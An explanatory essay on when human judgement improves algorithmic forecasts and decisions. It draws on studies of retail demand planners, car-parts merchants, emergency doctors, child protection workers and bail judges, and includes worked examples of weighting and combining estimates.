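How much to stock depends on the costs of running out and of overstocking. If a lost sale costs £3 and an unsold item costs £1, the shop should hold enough to meet demand in 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of weeks. The ordering software can make this calculation if the planner's forecast is an estimate of demand with no safety margin added. If the planner has already added 50 units for safety, the software will add its own reserve on top, and the company will pay for extra stock to cover the same risk twice. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*,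 report that Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov found that forecasters overestimated sales because they confused forecasts with stock decisions in this way.

More recently, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the change was large, while raising one was more likely to do harm. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues. According to Fildes and Goodwin, planners often change a forecast because the previous one had a large error, which may have been pure chance.

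Planners may still have useful knowledge. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the benefit of a few well-founded corrections can be lost among many made on a hunch.

### Adding 30 or splitting the difference

How a company combines a planner's knowledge with a forecast matters as much as whether she has that knowledge. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units next week, based on a sales history without promotions. The planner knows that the shop will run a promotion that week, and similar promotions have added about 30 units. She guesses that total sales will be 150.

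One option is to add 30 to the software's figure of 100, which gives 130. Another is to average that figure with 150, which gives 125. The results look similar, but averaging is a much worse method.

The planner's 150 includes the 30 sales she expects the promotion to add, so she must think the shop would sell 120 in an ordinary week. The software has already estimated ordinary sales from the full sales history, and her estimate is probably rougher.

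| | Ordinary sales | Promotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Planner's guess | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Average of the two | 110 | 15 | 125 |
| Software plus 30 | 100 | 30 | 130 |

Averaging includes only half of the promotion's effect, the one thing she knew that wasn't in the software's forecast. It also includes half of the difference between her estimate of ordinary sales and the software's. If the shop really would sell 100 in an ordinary week, the average is 15 too low for the promotion and 10 too high for ordinary sales, so the errors partly cancel. But if she had thought ordinary sales were 80, her total guess would have been 110 and the average 105, which is 25 too low. Adding 30 to the software's figure gives 130 in both cases, because it doesn't use her estimate of ordinary sales.

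In 1990 Blattberg and Hoch proposed giving equal weight to forecasts made independently by a model and a manager. When two estimates of the same quantity draw on different evidence, their average is often more accurate than either alone. If the planner's estimate of ordinary sales is as good as the software's, the company can average 100 and 120 to get 110. It should then add the full 30 for the promotion, for a total of 140, because there is no second estimate of the promotion's effect to average it with.

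Planners at the four companies had already seen the software's forecast when they made their own, so averaging the two halves every change they made. On later data, this reduced the average error of the forecasts the retailer's planners had raised from 47.7% to 38.5%, because their increases had been too large. For the forecasts they had lowered, it increased the error from 23.6% to 27.8%, because those changes had been about right or too small.

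Adding 30 units is correct only if 30 is the average effect of past promotions, rather than the effect of one memorable promotion, and if the software's forecast doesn't already include the promotion. If the shop ran the same promotion in the same week last year, a seasonal method may already have included 10 of those units in its forecast of 100, in which case the planner should add only 20.

### Why people average anyway

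People given an algorithm's forecast tend to average it with their own. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong expected people to give their own view roughly the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tested this in an online experiment where participants saw an algorithm's predictions, sometimes had such extra information, and predicted demand for 20 products. The results confirmed the bias, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

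The best weight for the planner's guess changes from week to week. In the promotion example, her guess of 150 would need a weight of 60% to bring the combined forecast to 130. In a week without a promotion, she might guess 120 against the software's 100. If her view of ordinary sales adds nothing, that guess should get a weight of zero. Always averaging the two forecasts would therefore give her guess too little weight in the promotion week and too much in the ordinary one.

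In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This alone reduced prediction error by 25%. Participants could work out which of their own facts the algorithm lacked, much as a planner could if she knew that the software's figure of 100 left out promotions. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced prediction error by 34%.

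A company can also avoid the problem by changing the question it asks. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information it hadn't used. Both kinds of answer were used as inputs to the algorithm, not as replacements for its output. Using simplified mathematical models, they proved that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

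Suppose, for simplicity, that a shop's software estimates ordinary sales perfectly, but local events push actual sales above or below that estimate with a standard deviation of 30 units. The manager knows about the events and estimates their effect with an error that has a standard deviation of 10 units.

If the shop asks her only for the adjustment and gives her answer the best possible weight, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 9.5 units. If it asks for her total forecast instead, her answer also includes her error about ordinary sales, with a standard deviation of, say, 20 units. The software can subtract its estimate of ordinary sales from her total, but it can't separate her knowledge of events from that error. It therefore has to give her answer less weight, and the standard deviation of the remaining error rises to about 18 units.

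Both errors are much smaller than the 30 units the shop would face if it ignored her, so even a person whose forecasts are worse than the software's can help. The advantage of asking for the adjustment disappears if she makes no random error about ordinary sales. It also shrinks if she misjudges the effect of events by 30 units instead of 10, which leaves errors of about 21 and 23.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. In a shop, however, the manager has to find out for herself what information the software has used. Until she knows, a question about "information the software doesn't have" is hard to answer.

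### Merchants who could overrule the software

Better forecasts help a shop only if they lead to better stock decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts that measured profit directly. Merchants, the employees responsible for the retailer's product ranges, could override decisions made by a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

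The average combined opposite effects, as merchants increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A new part has a short sales history, which gives the tool little data, but a merchant may know how many of the cars that use the part are reaching the age at which it wears out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history probably contains most of what the merchant knows.

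A later experiment had the opposite result overall. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) worked with a chain of spare parts shops where merchants could change the forecast that went into a stock algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran alone.

The two results fit the idea that people should supply information and leave the stock calculation to the software. A merchant who changes the forecast has to judge only demand, while one who changes an order must also weigh the cost of running out against the cost of holding stock. But neither experiment compared the two methods directly, and the retailers' tools, products and merchants may also have differed, so the method may not explain the whole difference in results.

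*Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* reports on an experiment covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The 10% of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for 66% of the total benefit from merchants' changes, and the top 20% accounted for 97%. The changes reduced profit among products between the 20th and 40th percentiles of earnings.

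Merchants didn't concentrate on the products where they could help. Among established products, they changed the forecasts of 82% of the high earners and 79% of the low earners. The researchers estimated that limiting merchants to the top 30% of products would have produced about 7% more benefit than letting them change any forecast.

Forecast accuracy followed a similar pattern. Merchants' changes reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by 29% for high earners and by 61% for the 521 growing products. The error rose for low earners, though not by enough to rule out chance.

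A merchant's change can increase the error even if she has real information, because it also adds random variation. If ε is the software's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the error changes by var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η). The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if −2 cov(ε, η) is greater than var(η).

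In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the merchants' changes reduced the variance of the error by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770. If the merchants had offset the software's errors about half as well, their changes would have made the forecasts worse. The calculation can't show whether they succeeded because they knew things the software didn't or because they read the same data better.

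Merchants increased profit more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, even though their forecasts for large suppliers' parts were not clearly more accurate than the software's. An error of 10 units costs much more on an expensive part than on a cheap one that will sell next month anyway, so a company that judges its planners only on percentage error may reward the wrong changes.

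### Forecasting models that can read about the promotion

The planners in the 2009 study worked with software that could use little beyond past sales. Language models can also use a promotion calendar, a weather forecast or an email from a supplier. *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes several ways of giving these models more context, including finding related sales or traffic records and text from other cities.

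*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) tested strategies for using such context. The best ones improved accuracy by up to 25–50%, measured by how much probability a forecast gave to values near the actual outcome. One successful strategy kept the numerical forecast separate from the reasoning about context, much as the planner does when she adds 30 to the software's 100.

The study also found an "execution gap", in which some models correctly explained how an event would affect the forecast but did not apply the effect to their numbers. The models it tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may make this mistake much less often. Its test cases came with a suitable description of the context, whereas in a company someone first has to find that information, for example in an email about a promotion.

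According to the special issue's editors, a study by Abolghasemi compared language models with human experts in retail, in both ordinary and promotional periods, and the models didn't consistently do better. The study is from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now.

Software is also starting to make the corrections that planners make. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that revise a baseline forecast through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. Human planners seldom documented their reasons this way. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Without those records, a company can't learn, for example, whether its planners usually overestimate the effect of a price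 cut.

Another approach is Human-Guided Learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights it gives to human judgement and to its own predictions. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested this method in a laboratory experiment and a field study, and found it more accurate than either letting people adjust the forecast or simply combining the human and algorithmic forecasts.

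These tools reduce the value of knowing about a promotion that is already in the company's calendar. A planner can still contribute facts that nobody has written down, such as a remark by a customer's buyer that the chain is about to drop a product. She may not have to estimate the effect, because once she enters the fact, the software can calculate the number of units from similar cases, as an insulin pump calculates a dose from a reported meal.

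They also make double counting more likely. If new software reads the calendar and forecasts 130, a planner who still adds 30 out of habit will order stock for 160 sales. She needs to know which facts the forecast already includes, and these may change with every update.

To catch such mistakes, a company has to keep the earlier forecasts as well as the final one. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting medicine sales under human supervision, stores the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts so that staff can compare the error before and after each change. It warns against ranking reviewers by the results alone, because a company may give its best planner the hardest products, and her forecasts may then have the largest errors.

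## Testing whether a person knows something the model does not

The test of whether a sales planner knows anything useful is whether she and the software make different mistakes. Comparing their accuracy won't show this, because she may be able to improve the software's forecasts even if her own are worse, or may have nothing to add even if hers are nearly as good.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose a model and an estate agent both estimate what houses will sell for, and neither is too high or too low on average. The model's errors have standard deviation s_m, the agent's have standard deviation s_h, and the correlation between them is r. If r is 0, knowing the agent's error on a house doesn't help predict the model's, and if r is close to 1, the two nearly always err in the same direction.

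A combined estimate gives the agent a weight of w and the model a weight of 1 − w. The weight that makes the error variance as small as possible is

w = (s_m² − r × s_m × s_h) ÷ (s_m² + s_h² − 2 × r × s_m × s_h)

and the error variance that remains is

s_m² × s_h² × (1 − r²) ÷ (s_m² + s_h² − 2 × r × s_m × s_h).

If we measure errors in units of £10,000 and set s_m = 1 and s_h = 2, the agent's errors are typically twice as large as the model's.

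| Correlation r | Agent's best weight | Error variance (model alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

At r = 0, the best weight for the agent's estimate is 0.2, and including it cuts the error variance by 20%, even though she is much less accurate than the model. Giving her estimate too much weight can erase this gain. A plain average of the two estimates has an error variance of 1.25, which is higher than the model's alone.

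At r = 0.5 her estimate should get no weight, however confident she is. This could happen if she reads the same property details as the model, arrives at the same figure and then moves it up or down on a hunch. Her errors then consist of the model's errors, with a variance of 1, plus her own noise. If the noise has a variance of 3, her total variance is 4, which gives s_h = 2 and r = 0.5.

In general, the weight reaches zero when r = s_m ÷ s_h. When r is higher, the weight is negative because the agent exaggerates the model's mistakes. If her figure is above the model's, the true price tends to be below the model's figure, so the best combined estimate moves away from hers. A negative weight is safe only if this pattern is stable.

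Nobody knows r in advance, so it has to be estimated from past sales. If the true value is 0.3, an estimate from 100 sales will typically be off by about 0.09, enough to move the agent's calculated weight anywhere between 0.06 and 0.14. The formula also applies the same weight to every house. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, this gives too little weight to an agent who usually has nothing to add but has just seen cracks in the walls of one house.

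### The swap test

A simpler test asks only whether a person's judgements contain any useful information that is missing from the model's inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed it to work without any theory of how the person thinks:

1. Collect past cases, with the model's inputs, the person's prediction and the outcome for each.
2. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
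3. Count the person's errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the person's two predictions. Then count the errors again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times, and see how often a reshuffled set has as few errors as the original.

Suppose two patients look the same to the model, and a doctor admits the first and sends the second home. If she knew nothing else useful, she could just as easily have done the reverse, so her real decisions should fit the outcomes no better than swapped ones. Randomly swapping decisions within such pairs 99 times gives 100 sets of decisions, including the original. If all 99 fit the outcomes worse than the original, the p-value is 0.01, because an uninformed doctor's real decisions would fit best by chance only 1 time in 100.

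Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days.

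The doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of those outcomes, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time and would have caught 97% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

The swap test, which used 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, gave a different result. In 956 pairs, swapping the decisions would have left the number of errors unchanged, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. Swapping would have added errors in 42 of the other 44 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine facts, there would have been about 22 pairs of each kind. The p-value was about 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 reshuffles can give.

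The doctors therefore knew something that the score left out. It may have been whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't among the nine facts. In those 44 pairs the doctors made four errors, while coin tosses would have made about 44, so the doctors' extra information prevented only about 40 errors among 2,000 patients.

A positive result doesn't mean that only a person can supply the information. If the doctors were considering whether patients took blood thinners, the hospital could add that to the score. The test also doesn't show how to combine the doctor's judgement with the model's, or whether the doctor should make the final decision.

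A negative result can mean there was too little data. With 100 pairs, swapping would have added errors in five and removed them in one, for a p-value of 0.061. The test also works poorly when a model has hundreds of inputs, because few cases then look alike. If the cases in a pair are similar but not identical, the person may be reacting to a small difference that the model can also detect.

The most serious problem arises when a decision changes the outcome. If admitting a patient prevents a crisis, the correct decision to admit will look like a false alarm. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on urgent treatment, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. Both facts reduce the problem in their data, but it would be severe wherever the person making the prediction also treats the patient.

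Matching on the model's inputs tests for facts that those inputs lack, while matching on its output also tests for inputs that the model weighed badly. Running both versions on the car-parts merchants' forecasts could show whether the merchants knew facts that the software lacked.

### How much information goes unused

A p-value shows that a person has information the model lacks, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure its value by imagining an ideal user who knows exactly how each signal relates to the outcome and always makes the best decision. The value a person adds to the machine is this user's average payoff from seeing both judgements, minus the average payoff from seeing only the machine's. Reversing the roles gives the value the machine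 adds to the person. Both figures are upper limits, and real users will usually gain less.

The test uses the expected payoff because a good decision can turn out badly. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who acts on the most likely diagnosis for a skin mark, melanoma, when the patient actually has psoriasis. Scoring her in hindsight would count a sensible decision as a mistake and treat a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary test.

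Guo and colleagues used their measure on judgements from 5,524 people who had tried to spot deepfakes, videos altered by AI. The available information consisted of the people's judgements, an AI model's predictions and seven features of each video, such as blurring or a flickering face. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total value of this information, and the people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions carried about 30%, but they would have done far better by copying the predictions.

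The people and the AI also missed different things. Information about flickering faces would have improved the people's decisions more than the AI's, while information about whether someone in the video had dark skin would have improved the AI's more. The percentages depend on which seven features the researchers chose, since a viewer might notice something that none of those features covers.

In a second experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only four facts that the participants could understand. The other also used two facts that the researchers had disguised, so its estimates contained more information that the participants lacked. An ideal user would have gained more than twice as much from this model, but the participants'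 errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with it and 6.0 with the other.

Highlighting the facts behind the second model's extra information increased the reduction to 6.9 points, whereas a standard explanation of its predictions did no better than no explanation. People seem to use a machine's extra information better when they can see which facts it comes from.

### What hundreds of experiments found

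The deepfake result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of which predate generative AI, to look for complementarity, where a person and a system together do better than either alone. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen performance when the AI was better.

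*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but the combinations were not complementary. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

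This second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. It also sets a high bar, because it uses whichever party scored higher in each experiment, and that party was sometimes only luckier. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors by the AI agents may remain.

Results varied widely between experiments, and the average isn't limited to people who had facts the AI lacked. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, as the car-parts merchants and their stock software did, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

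### Counting the same evidence twice

People may waste a machine's information because they mistake old evidence for new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83%.

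If the doctor and the AI have looked at the same X-ray and always flag the same patients, the AI's agreement adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes that agreement for an independent second opinion will put the chance at 83% and may order a risky treatment.

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this mistake, in which the person and the machine each average a set of equally good clues. They measure overlap as the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Suppose a person has ten clues, each with an error variance of 1, and the machine has four, three of which she already has. The variance of her own estimate is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.100. If she could pick out the machine's one new clue and add it to hers, the variance would fall to 1 ÷ 11 = 0.091. If she treats all four as new, she counts three clues twice and the variance rises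 to 0.102, which is slightly worse than if she had ignored the machine.

In this model, the machine always helps if the person already has less than half of its clues. If she has more than half, a weak machine does harm, and the machine helps only when it is strong enough for its new clues to outweigh the double counting. When the overlap is very high, the person and machine together never outperform the better of the two alone, however able the machine is.

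If the machine keeps improving and she keeps double counting, the machine alone will eventually do better than the two together. Amin and colleagues describe automation as unavoidable under those conditions, but their conclusion assumes that she never learns. If she combined the evidence correctly, she could always add what only she knew, however good the machine became. The researchers also expect overlap to stay roughly constant as AI models improve, as long as the models draw on the same kinds of data, but a new sensor would change it.

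One way to avoid double counting is to give people facts instead of a prediction, since they can recognise a fact they already have. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) studied software that picks out the most informative facts in each case. They used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis to simulate a reader who takes each fact at face value. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the reader's losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. This also worked better than showing all 43 facts, because some facts mislead a reader who doesn't interpret them perfectly. No real people took part, and they may react differently.

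### Errors that offset each other

In the estate agent's table, the largest gain came at r = −0.5, when one party tends to be too high where the other is too low. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that negative correlation can also guarantee a benefit even if nobody knows exactly how good the AI is.

They assume that a forecaster knows how reliable her own forecasts are and can compare them with the AI's, but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can use a cautious rule that is certain to reduce her average squared error. She works out what the AI usually predicts when she makes a given forecast. If the AI's actual prediction is higher or lower than that, she moves her forecast a small step in the same direction. For example, if the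 AI usually predicts 58 when she predicts 60, and today it predicts 70, the difference is 12. She might add a tenth of that and forecast 61.2. The less she can assume about the AI, the smaller the step must be.

If the errors are positively correlated, the rule works only when the AI is good enough and the person is poor enough. The covariance of their errors must be smaller than the product of the AI's minimum covariance with the truth and the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If the minimum is 0.5 and error makes up 20% of the variation, the covariance of the errors must be below 0.1. For an expert with only 5% error, it must be below 0.025.

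Byun and Wilder then looked at real forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everybody makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlation was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts such as asking the AI to argue against the obvious answer, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

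The contrarian prompt made the AI's predictions of the experiments less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.029 to 0.035. But it also changed the correlation to −0.34, and combining the AI's predictions with the human ones then cut the human error by about 6%, compared with 3% before. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more accurate, but greater accuracy alone would not make their errors differ from people's.

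### Child protection workers who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how experienced staff respond when a system gives them bad information. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from county records. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases.

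The fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values, so some families' scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later compared the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose scores were too low, but about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

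Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the software marked as default investigations, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

The staff could correct the scores because they had the caller's account and could still open the original records, which were accurate. They had also learned to read those records before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the operators who would replace those who had learned to run a plant by hand.

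The study compares workers with a broken model, so it doesn't show that they could improve a working one. Much of what they contributed was information the model should have had anyway. However, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found one benefit that didn't depend on the fault. Workers using the model made less racially unequal decisions than the model would have made alone.

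A randomised trial in another county provides better evidence on a working model. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of workers a similar score for some reported families but not for others, with a total sample of 4,681. Children in the families with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

The teams considered more than the score when deciding what to investigate. The model used only a family's past records, while the workers also had the new allegation. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, the workers paid more attention to what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They inferred this from the data because the law and practical constraints ruled out a trial group in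 which the algorithm made the decisions.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial have done much worse. Their overrides are hard to evaluate because a court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if the judge releases them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to address this problem. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The data came from one US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

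A court that looked only at the average would ban overrides and lose the benefit of its best judges. These judges may do better because of what they pay attention to. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges. When researchers gave a model more information about each case, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately. This suggests that the better judges were responding to relevant facts, though the sample was small.

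The child protection workers may have done better than most judges because they discussed each case in a team, or because the allegation gave them a recent, relevant fact that the score left out. The two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A court could let only the judges with a good record override the algorithm, but it would have to allow for luck. If the court tested the records of 60 judges with no useful knowledge at the 5% significance level, about three would pass. Testing those three again on later cases would usually rule them out, since an uninformed judge has a 5% chance of passing each test and so a 1 in 400 chance of passing both.
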